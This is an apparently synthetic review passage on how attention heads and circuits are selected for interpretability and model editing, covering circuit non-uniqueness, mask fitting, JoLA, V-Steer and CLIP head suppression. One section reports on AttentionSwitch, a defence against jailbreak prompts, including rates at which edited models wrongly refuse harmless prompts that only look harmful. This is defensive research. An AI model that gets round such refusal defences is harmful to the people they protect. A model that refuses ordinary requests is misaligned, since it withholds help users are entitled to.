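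Ablations suggest that the labels are not mostly noise. Nam and colleagues started from the fitted gates and switched heads off in order of their scores. Switching off the facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off the interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off the irrelevant heads made almost no difference. However, they ran this test in the gated model that the search had produced, so it confirms each head's role only alongside those gates. A head's role in the intact model may differ.

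A comparison with causal mediation analysis, which patches single heads between matched prompts, gives more independent support. In the 3B instruction-tuned model, the heads this analysis identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, because a head that matters in one fit can look irrelevant in another.

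Three further tests would help to separate several sufficient sets from unstable optimisation:

- Compare the loss of all fits on held-out text. Real alternatives should do about equally well, and failed searches should do worse.
- Start a new fit from another seed's result. If the gates stay there, that result is a stable optimum.
- Take two selected sets and, in the intact model, ablate the heads that only one of them contains. If the other set is a working alternative, the model should still perform the task.

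### Many sets that all work

For one task in GPT-2, repeated searches found different sets of connections that performed the task well, so failed optimisation can't explain the differences. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched 20 times, from random starting values, for sets that can complete a sentence with the correct name when every other connection is set to zero. The sets contained an average of 987 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and the model ranked the correct name higher in 99.95% of cases. Only 20 connections appeared in every set. When the search penalised reusing connections from earlier sets, that number fell to 11 and accuracy was still 99.6%.

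Chen and colleagues understate the shared structure when they call it negligible. The 20 sets from random starts covered 6,560 connections in total and had 11 in common. Random sets of the same size would cover about 15,000 and almost certainly have none in common. The 11 shared connections gave over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them gave 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found working circuits without them only after the researchers split the task by the order of the two names and searched for each half separately. Whether the task has a core set of connections therefore depends on whether the two name orders count as one task or two.

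How similar the selected circuits are also depends on the objective. On the name task, the least similar pair of circuits found by Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when the objective rewarded only the task answer and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. Fewer circuits satisfy the second objective because it is stricter.

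Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided optimisation problems in the circuit search by testing every possible circuit in a very small network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the correct answer. They then trained other networks and counted the explanations for each, where an explanation is a circuit plus a logical function for each of its neurons. No network had exactly one explanation. The median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

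These counts partly reflect the definition, which doesn't require a circuit to be minimal, so a small circuit and a larger one that contains it can both count. Networks that learned up to four tasks at once also had fewer explanations, and a language model learns far more than four. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

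They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any set that lets them do so reliably. Uniqueness is needed only to claim that the model performs the task with this set and no other components.

### Fitting a mask as a form of training

Fitting a mask uses examples, a loss and gradient descent, just as training does. Researchers have taught networks new tasks by learning masks while keeping the weights fixed. A fitted mask might therefore create a solution that the intact model doesn't use.

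Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021, *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*) fitted masks over BERT's neurons, together with a small output classifier, and repeated this on copies of BERT with random weights to measure how much a mask can learn. The scores below are percentages on each task's usual measure.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
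| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, masks on random layers score within six points of masks on the trained model. A high tagging score is weak evidence about what BERT's layers had learned, since a word's identity often reveals its part of speech. Dependency parsing, which links the words of a sentence grammatically, distinguishes trained from random layers much better. The scores on random networks are not due to the masks alone, because the classifier was trained too.

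Masks learn much less than ordinary training does. Fine-tuning all the weights of the fully random network gave 74.5 on dependency parsing, compared with 39.8 for the mask. Head gates have even less capacity to learn, because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads while the neuron masks had 55,296 variables. But using few variables doesn't fully prevent learning. Cao and colleagues still got high accuracy on tagging and parsing with only 72 masks, one per weight matrix, although they trained a classifier here too.

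The corresponding control for head gating is to fit the same gates on a model with random weights, or on the trained model with shuffled answers. If these gates score equally well, the original score is not evidence about what the trained model does.

Tests on new inputs answer part of the objection, because a mask that fits only its training examples will fail on others. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to suppress a model's ability to do five vocabulary tasks, such as giving antonyms, when the prompt demonstrates the task with examples, but to preserve it when the prompt gives an instruction. On a sixth, held-out task, accuracy with example prompts fell to zero.

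The gates were less reliable at preserving performance. When each of the six tasks was left out in turn, accuracy with instructions held up on three of them. Accuracy at turning singular words into plurals fell from 98% to 21%. Gates fitted the other way round, to preserve learning from examples, did so on four of the six tasks.

Agreement between seeds is also evidence against part of the objection. If a fit simply created its own solution, fits with different seeds would often select different heads. Agreement is not proof, however, because the same examples and objective could lead every fit to the same artificial solution.

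Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute about edits that may activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argued that such edits can misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations based on them still predict and control the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because an edit can reliably control behaviour without showing which pathway the model uses when it isn't edited.

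The GPT-2 circuits raise the same question. Chen and colleagues believe that the alternative sets are all active in normal operation, but they tested each one with about 97% of the connections set to zero. These tests show that each set can do the task in a severely reduced network, but they are weaker evidence about how the full network does it.

### What training leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues also constructed a model with three attention heads that is simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns two tasks in which U, V and W are random values of +1 or −1:

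- Task A: the inputs are U and V, and the correct answer is b·V.
- Task B: the inputs are U and W, and the correct answer is a·U + c·W.

The model's prediction reduces to

w₀·U + w₁·V + w₂·W

where each weight is the sum of contributions from the three heads. Task A needs w₀ = 0 and task B needs w₀ = a. Training on both equally gives the compromise w₀ = a/2, with w₁ = b and w₂ = c.

The loss depends only on these sums. If a = 2, the heads' contributions to w₀ must add up to 1, but they could be 1, 0 and 0, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The complete model behaves identically in both cases, but ablating the first head removes the whole U term in the first case and half of it in the second. So even an exact training optimum doesn't determine how the heads divide the features.

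The starting weights determine which head gets each feature. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are random and small enough, gradient descent concentrates each feature almost entirely in one head, and every head is equally likely to get it. With probability 4/9, the head that gets U has neither V nor W. For a = 2, removing that head lowers the squared error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises it on task B from 1 to 4.

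In this model, U has a definite location after training, and ablations can find it. Retraining from different starting weights could put U in a different head without changing how the complete model behaves. The result is therefore a reason not to transfer a set of heads between training runs, but it doesn't show that one trained model contains several equally good sets.

The proof requires fixed input features and restricted weight matrices. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the same process explains the gains in SmolLM3. They also acknowledge that they have not adequately tested whether they would get the same heads with different samples of problems.

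### An optimised head mask with several checks

Zou and colleagues give a more thorough example in their study of whether models can report changes to their own activations. A run is "injected" if it includes a concept vector and "clean" if it doesn't. The table shows what happens when the outputs of the 32 heads selected by their masks are replaced with those heads' outputs from the other kind of run.

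| Result | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run: model reports a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with 32 heads from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injected run: model answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with 32 heads from a clean run | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |

These results come from concepts and candidate words that were not used in the search. They are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, only one of which the researchers used to select the heads. The effect was in the expected direction for every labelling in every model.

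They repeated the search in Gemma over a wider range of layers to check their choice of candidates. The added earlier layers held 56% of the candidate heads, but the two masks had only 5 and 2 of their 32 heads there. The swapped outputs also come from real runs of the same prompt, so each is a value the head can produce, even if the combination is unusual.

The researchers also compared these 32 heads with one or two later heads in each model, which they had found by patching heads one at a time. They took the 32 heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the 32 heads' position in 3% to 5%. This supports the view that the 32 heads mainly affect whether a model reports a change, while the later heads mainly affect which position it names.

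There is therefore strong evidence for a large effect on new inputs, but weaker evidence that these particular 32 heads determine whether the model reports. Beating random sets doesn't show that a set is complete or unique, and the masks for the two directions shared only about half of their heads. The concepts also came from the 300 that each model had located most accurately, so the results may not extend to other concepts.

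### The same standard for separate scores

Ranking components by single ablations uses no random starting values, so it gives the same order every time on the same data. But this repeatability is not evidence that the selected set is unique, because the ranking can miss the same redundant components on every run.

Chen and colleagues found a striking case in the three core connections of the name task. They removed them from the otherwise intact GPT-2:

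| Core connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Ablating one connection alone has an effect of at most 0.2 percentage points, which gives almost no reason to select it. But ablating any two together has an effect of more than 68 points.

Gradient scores can also change with the prompts. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, attribution patching selected different sets of connections, and the sets overlapped less the larger they were. The task was the same, so the ranking partly depended on the names, which should not matter.

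Some procedures can make a selection more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents one for image classifiers, and the sets selected in any two of 40 runs had a Jaccard similarity above 0.95. Each run used 1,000 random deletion masks, and that many random draws can make a result repeatable even when other sets would work equally well.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a simpler check that works for both rankings and learned masks. It repeats the search on three resamples of the data and reports the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits. This similarity can be high even if every run misses the same component. One can look for such components by applying the additivity test described earlier to groups of low-scoring components.

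## Selecting components for model editing

Editing a model successfully doesn't require knowing which components it normally uses for a behaviour. The edit only has to work at the chosen components, and a set of components that works well for one kind of edit can work poorly for another.

### Why the best set depends on the edit

Let a be a head's output and d the gradient of the metric with respect to a, where a higher metric is better. Attribution patching estimates the effect of zero ablation as −a·d. By the same reasoning, adding a small vector v changes the metric by about v·d. Unlike the effect of ablation, this change does not depend on what the head already outputs.

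In a simple example, heads P and Q each output a single number. Head P passes on information that differs between prompts, so its output and gradient are both positive on half of the prompts and both negative on the other half. Head Q's output is close to zero on this task, but later layers would respond strongly to a larger one.

| Head | Output | Gradient | Loss from ablation | Gain from adding 1 |
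|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, half of the prompts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| P, other half | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Q, all prompts | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Ablation ranks P far above Q, but adding a constant vector to P's output helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the rest, so the average gain is zero. Q is the better place to add a constant vector. P would be useful only for an edit that computes a different vector for each prompt.

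Multiplying a head's output by c changes the metric by (c − 1)·a·d. This estimate gives the same ranking of heads for rescaling and ablation, apart from the sign, so an ablation ranking is a reasonable guide to which heads to amplify.

None of this involves interactions between heads. A joint search over ablations would find the best set of heads to ablate, but that set could still be the wrong one for adding vectors.

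### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a mismatch of this kind for factual knowledge. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues had used this method to argue that middle MLP layers store facts, and had designed a weight update called ROME to rewrite facts in those layers.

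Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of the language model GPT-J. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing the fact at that layer worked. The layer alone predicted success much better.

They also tried other editing tasks. Causal tracing had some predictive value in one of them, where the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. That task closely resembles what causal tracing measures, but even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

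ROME changes one layer at a time, so interactions within a selected set can't explain its results. A more likely explanation is that restoring an activation and overwriting a weight are different operations. Tracing finds where the original information passes through, while an edit has to insert new information that later layers will use, which may be possible in many places.

Two later papers report different findings on how much the location of an edit matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to choosing components by their effect on the output. When they instead edited the components that look up a fact, the edits carried over better to other question formats, had fewer side effects and were harder to undo by further training. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in which optimised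 edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model.

These results are compatible because the tests differ. A flexible enough edit may change the output when applied at any of many locations, but it may survive rephrasing and retraining at only some of them.

### Selecting before training or during it

When the content of the edit is itself learned, the set effect depends on both the set S and the edit's parameters θ, such as the added vectors:

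maximise f(S, θ) over S and θ, subject to |S| ≤ k

Select-then-edit methods choose the set of components S using a score, then train the edit parameters θ. Inference-Time Intervention and Head Pursuit also choose heads first, though they don't train the edit by gradient descent. Select-while-editing methods adjust S and θ together. On the data used for the search, the best joint solution can't be worse than the best sequential one, because a joint search could also choose the sequential solution. But the search may fail to find the best joint solution, or may find one that does worse on new data.

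The method in *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) first trains a scaling vector for every attention head and ranks the heads by the size of these vectors. It then keeps the top 3% to 10% of heads, discards the scaling vectors, and trains a new vector to add to each selected head's output. The scores aren't entirely separate, because all the scaling vectors train together. However, they measure how useful it is to rescale a head, whereas the final edit adds a vector. The ranking was still useful, because heads selected for the task itself could give better results than heads selected for a different task.

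Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, criticise this mismatch. They also object that the user must set the number of heads by hand and that the choice can't change once the second stage begins. Their own method, JoLA, trains both kinds of edit along with the selection:

new output = (1 + m₁·c) ⊙ a + m₂·v

Here c and v are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each head has two selection variables, m₁ for the scaling and m₂ for the added vector. If both are 0, the head is unchanged. The paper calls these variables gates, but they scale the edit, not the head's own output. Both follow the Hard-Concrete distribution, and the loss penalises the expected number of gates above 0.

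During training, the vector v and its selection variable m₂ each affect the other's gradient. If h is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the new output, the gradient for v is m₂·h and the gradient for m₂ is v·h. The prediction error therefore can't change v while m₂ is 0. JoLA avoids this by starting with every selection variable open and closing more of them as training goes on. This resembles backward selection, except that the edits keep changing while the set shrinks.

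A head with a small m₂ isn't necessarily unimportant, since halving m₂ and doubling v gives the same edit. JoLA keeps the expected value of each variable as part of the final edit, so it needs no rounding. It ignores only variables close to 0, and Lai and colleagues report that this has no effect on performance.

### What JoLA's results can show

The main comparison used 200 training examples per task. LoRA, one of the baselines, trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. The reasoning columns give average accuracy on eight commonsense tests, and MMLU-Pro is a set of ten-option questions from 14 subjects.

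| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.7 | 40.0 | 78.7 | 37.2 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 69.9 | 43.1 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 78.3 | 46.2 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 82.4 | 51.6 |

JoLA leads in every column, but its lead over LoFiT can't be attributed to joint selection alone, because JoLA both scales activations and adds vectors to them, while LoFiT's final edit only adds vectors. The extra scaling may explain only part of the gap, since Lai and colleagues tested the two operations separately and found that adding vectors consistently helped more than scaling.

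The treatment of hyperparameters is a more serious problem. The baseline scores are averages over five settings, which for LoFiT varied the number of heads from 32 to 128 and the learning rate by a factor of ten. These averages include poor settings that a user would reject after checking held-out data. The paper describes this averaging for "each method" in one place and only for the baselines in another, so it is unclear whether JoLA's scores are averages too.

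The individual scores suggest that poor settings affected the results. Llama scored 12 points lower on MMLU-Pro with LoFiT than without any edit. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, LoFiT lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 54.0%, while JoLA left it at 76.0%, so JoLA's whole advantage on PIQA came from avoiding that drop. On two other reasoning tests, ARC-e and WinoGrande, JoLA beat LoFiT by only about 2 points.

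Some of the improvement over the unedited models probably comes from learning the answer format. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing should give about 50%, but the unedited Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.5%. The scoring accepts only exact matches, and the model presumably answered in the wrong form. JoLA raised the score to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. The best heads to edit for teaching a format may differ from the best heads to edit for improving reasoning.

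Three ablation experiments come closer to isolating the effect of selecting heads. In one, Lai and colleagues removed the selection variables, and performance fell. This keeps the form of the edit constant, but it compares choosing heads with editing all of them. In another, using one shared selection variable for scaling and adding worked less well than using two separate ones, so the best heads for the two operations seem to differ.

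The third experiment replaced JoLA's selection with three other methods, and JoLA did better than all of them, especially with little data. Only one of the three trains a separate model to rank the heads. Another also selects heads jointly, through a relaxed top-k step, so its lower score is evidence only about how to run a joint search. The most direct test would train JoLA's edit on the heads that LoFiT selects, which none of the three comparisons does.

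### A jailbreak defence that separates the two choices

*AttentionSwitch* includes a better control. The method defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. It multiplies the outputs of 20% of the attention heads by factors between 1/5 and 5. For each token, it calculates the factor from the head's query vector, which helps determine where the head attends, so the same head can have different factors on different prompts.

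The method first trains the factors with every head active, then trains the factors and the selection together, and finally fixes the selected heads and continues to train their factors. In the table, the sequential versions choose the heads before training the factors, and the versions with fixed factors use one learned factor per head for all inputs. One version takes its heads from ASGuard, an earlier defence that ranks heads by their connection to jailbreaks. The figures are averages over five models after training on 30 prompts.

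| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| ASGuard's heads | 94.7% | 97.5% |
| Sequential selection | 92.7% | 97.4% |
| All heads | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| Joint selection, fixed factors | 82.9% | 97.6% |
| Sequential selection, fixed factors | 80.8% | 97.3% |

Joint selection outperforms sequential selection in all five models, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. These differences are larger than the variation between three training runs of the joint version. The size of the advantage depends on the ranking used for comparison: 7.3% of attacks succeed with sequential selection, 5.3% with ASGuard's ranking, and 3.4% with joint selection.

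The form of the edit matters much more here than the method of selecting heads. Letting the factor vary with the query adds 13.7 points with joint selection and 11.9 with sequential selection. Selecting heads jointly instead of sequentially adds 3.9 points when the factor can vary and 2.1 when it is fixed.

Editing all heads scored lower on new prompts than editing only 20% of them, even though it could reproduce any 20% solution by giving the remaining heads a factor of 1, which leaves them unchanged. The lower score must therefore come from how the method trains or generalises. The same is true of JoLA without selection variables, which can leave a head unchanged by setting its vectors to zero. Restricting a learned edit to fewer heads can therefore help, even though it removes options.

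Editing a smaller set of heads still worked better with more training data. With 120 training prompts, the model refused 99.1% of attacks when 20% of the heads were edited and 96.7% when all of them were. The gap in percentage points is smaller than with 30 prompts, but more than three times as many attacks still succeeded when every head was edited. Very small sets did badly. With 30 training prompts and 1% of the heads edited, the model refused 77.6% of attacks.

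On average, two repeated runs shared about 74% of their selected heads, compared with 20% for random sets, and their refusal rates were nearly the same. As with circuits, more than one set of heads can give a good result.

### Suppressing heads in an image model

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, compared selecting attention heads separately with two joint searches. They edited the image-text model CLIP so that it would find the right image for a caption more often. Their edit divides a head's attention to the parts of the image by ten, then rescales all the attention weights to add up to 1. Most of the attention can then go to a special token that summarises the image.

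The separate method tests each of the 144 heads in the image encoder and suppresses every head whose suppression alone improves retrieval. The first joint method is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 48 sets of heads and combines and randomly changes the better ones for up to 100 generations. The second joint method learns a suppression strength for each head by gradient descent, so it can also suppress heads partially. All three methods chose heads in a Chinese version of CLIP using the same 1,000 pairs of images and captions. The table gives the percentage of captions for which the right image was among the top results, averaged over the top 1, top 5 and top 10.

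| Method | Test set | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.1 | 41.7 |
| All heads that help alone | 82.6 | 43.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 83.8 | 46.0 |
| Learned suppression | 84.3 | 46.1 |

On the whole dataset, where each caption is compared with many more images, the joint methods improve the score almost three times as much as separate selection does. On the test set, separate selection improves the score a little over half as much as the genetic algorithm does. The test set comparison is more reliable because the whole dataset includes the pairs used to choose heads.

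The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of interactions between heads. Separate selection takes every head that helps on its own, so its set can differ in size from the one the genetic algorithm finds. It also ranks heads by retrieval scores, while the genetic algorithm maximises how much closer a caption is to its own image than to the most similar wrong image. Ranking heads individually by the genetic algorithm's measure, and keeping the same number of heads, would show how much searching over combinations adds.

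Neither joint method is always better. On English versions of CLIP, the genetic algorithm was ahead by 0.6 points for the smallest and largest models, and the two methods tied for the middle one. On the largest Chinese model, learned suppression was ahead by 1.0 point on the test set. Its lead was much larger when the task was to search the whole dataset for an image's caption, where it scored 54.0, compared with 47.1 for the genetic algorithm and 42.9 for the unedited model. Learned suppression can set a different strength for each component, while the genetic algorithm suppresses components fully, so this difference may come from how the components are edited as well as how they are chosen.

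Gradient descent took 2 to 8 minutes on eight graphics cards, depending on model size, while the genetic algorithm took 30 minutes to 3 hours. Lin and colleagues recommend the genetic algorithm for hardware that can't calculate gradients. They also found that the genetic algorithm's selection score kept improving in the last 30% of generations after performance on new data had stopped doing so, which means a longer search mainly fitted the selection data.

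### A ranking that matches its edit

Separate scoring can work well if the score measures what the edit changes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses direct logit attribution to make models follow system instructions. These instructions are written by developers and should take priority over conflicting user requests, such as a request for French when the system instruction requires English.

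A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it attends to. The head's direct contribution to a logit therefore splits into one term per token. Let φ_A be the sum of these terms over the tokens of the system instruction, and φ_B the sum over the user's conflicting request. Both refer to the token that the model is about to produce, such as a French "Je". The method, V-Steer, selects a head if

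φ_B > φ_A + ε

where ε is a small margin. It then multiplies the head's value vectors by 1 + γ₊ for the system instruction and by 1 − γ₋ for the user's request. The edit changes the head's direct contribution by exactly

γ₊·φ_A − γ₋·φ_B

If the two strengths are equal, this is −γ·(φ_B − φ_A). Every selected head then pushes the unwanted token down by more than γ·ε. The score measures the same quantity that the edit changes, unlike when someone ranks components by ablation to choose where to add vectors.

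Two other features of V-Steer make interactions less of a problem. It chooses the heads anew for each prompt, so it doesn't need one set that works across a dataset. It also edits value vectors that the model has already computed and stored. These edits don't change the stored vectors of later layers, so they can affect one another only while the model processes the tokens it generates afterwards. The formula leaves out those effects.

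In one test with simple conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction on 6.8% of prompts without V-Steer's edit and 83.5% with it. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 14.2% to 83.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 10.1% to 74.2%. These results show that a large change in behaviour is possible without a joint search, but they only compare the edit with no edit, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right heads. PASTA, an earlier method, tests steering each candidate head on validation data, which can mean testing 1,024 heads for a small Llama model. V-Steer needs one forward pass over the prompt.

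### Side effects

Ranking components by their effect on a target behaviour doesn't measure what else they do. For example, in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability. They applied causal head gating separately to confident errors and to confident correct answers. When they removed all attention heads that facilitated confident errors, accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option questions, fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

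This is unsurprising, because a confident wrong answer depends on much of the same processing as a correct one: the model has to process the question, identify the options and produce a letter. Gates that preserve wrong answers will therefore also keep the heads for these steps active.

The final method removes far fewer heads. It combines the heads that facilitate confident errors with those that don't facilitate confident correct answers, ranks them by the larger of their gate values from the two fits, and sets only the top six to eight to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 61.2% accuracy on MMLU and an average gap of 0.049 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's confidence without changing its answers, gave 60.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.057. The difference between the gaps is about as large as the variation between runs. The improvement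 was clearer on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, where the gap was 0.037 with the final method and 0.056 with temperature scaling.

The candidates came from a joint search, but the final set came from a ranking and was fully ablated in an otherwise intact model, a combination the search had never tested. The ranking rule also has a weakness, because a head that harms correct answers should have a low gate value in both fits, which puts it near the bottom of the list. If the values come from the fits on correct answers, the rule would remove an irrelevant head from that group before a harmful one.

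Ren and colleagues also tested a random set, and accuracy again fell sharply, to 21%. Removing six to eight random heads is unlikely to reduce accuracy that much, so the random set was probably much larger. Two better controls would each remove six to eight heads, one choosing them at random and the other by their ranking in single ablations.

### Preservation terms

Instead of limiting the damage by keeping the set small, one can include the damage in the objective:

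maximise f(S) − μ·D(S)

Here D(S) measures how much the edit changes the model's behaviour on reference data, and μ sets the weight given to that change. Separate scores can also take reference data into account, as in COAR. But the damage from editing several components together often differs from the sum of the damage from editing each one alone, even when their effects on the model's outputs are additive.

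Suppose D is the squared change in one reference logit, and μ is 1. Four heads have these effects:

| Head | Effect on the target | Change in the reference logit | Separate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

With a budget of two heads, ranking heads by their separate scores selects heads 3 and 4, which are worth 4.7 together. Heads 1 and 2 are worth 6 together because their changes to the reference logit cancel. If both had changed it by +1, editing them together would have caused damage of 4, twice the sum of their separate damages. Only a method that evaluates the heads together can detect whether their changes cancel or compound.

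Relying on cancellation is also risky, because the changes from heads 1 and 2 cancel on the reference data but may not cancel on other inputs. In that case, heads 3 and 4 might have been safer, even though they scored lower in the search.

The loss in *AttentionSwitch* includes a preservation term, which rewards the edited model for answering harmless prompts as the original model did. These prompts make up half of the training set. On new prompts of a similar kind, the share that the models answered fell only from 99.1% to 97.7% on average. MMLU scores stayed at 57.7%.

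The protection was weaker for prompts that only look harmful, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" Without the defence, the five models wrongly refused 8.6% of these. This rose to 10.1% after training on 30 prompts and to 13.0% after training on 120. The extra harmful prompts strengthened refusal, but the extra harmless ones were ordinary instructions, which did little to teach the models how to handle borderline cases.

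A method can use a preservation term without joint selection. The sequential versions select heads first but train the factors with the same loss as the joint versions, and they answered almost as many ordinary prompts. When the factors could vary, the sequential version wrongly refused 14.4% of prompts that only look harmful, compared with 10.1% for the joint version. With fixed factors, the sequential version's rate was 0.4 points lower than the joint version's.

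Restricting what the edit can change may protect the model more than the preservation data do. Fine-tuning all weights on the same number of prompts (15 harmful and 15 harmless) left the model answering only 25% of ordinary prompts. A few examples can be enough to constrain an edit that only changes the strength of existing outputs, but not one that changes billions of weights.

The CLIP experiments show that editing a model can harm its performance on data unlike that used to select the components. Lin and colleagues chose heads using captioned photographs, then tested the edited model on the ReCoS benchmark. On natural images, the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% with the genetic algorithm and 77.5% with learned suppression. On synthetic images, such as pictures of code and formulas, it fell from 17.1% to 14.6% and 14.3% respectively.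 Both joint methods lowered this score because neither objective included synthetic images.

They attribute the decline partly to the difference between the two kinds of image and partly to CLIP not being trained to reason about code or numbers. The second reason can explain why the scores started low, but not why they fell.

Lin and colleagues also tried to improve the classification of ImageNet photographs by adding 500 examples in the style of that task to the selection data and repeating the search. With the genetic algorithm, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.2%, while its retrieval score on the original kind of data fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. Adding images of code and formulas might similarly prevent some of the losses on ReCoS, if one set of heads can work for both kinds of image.
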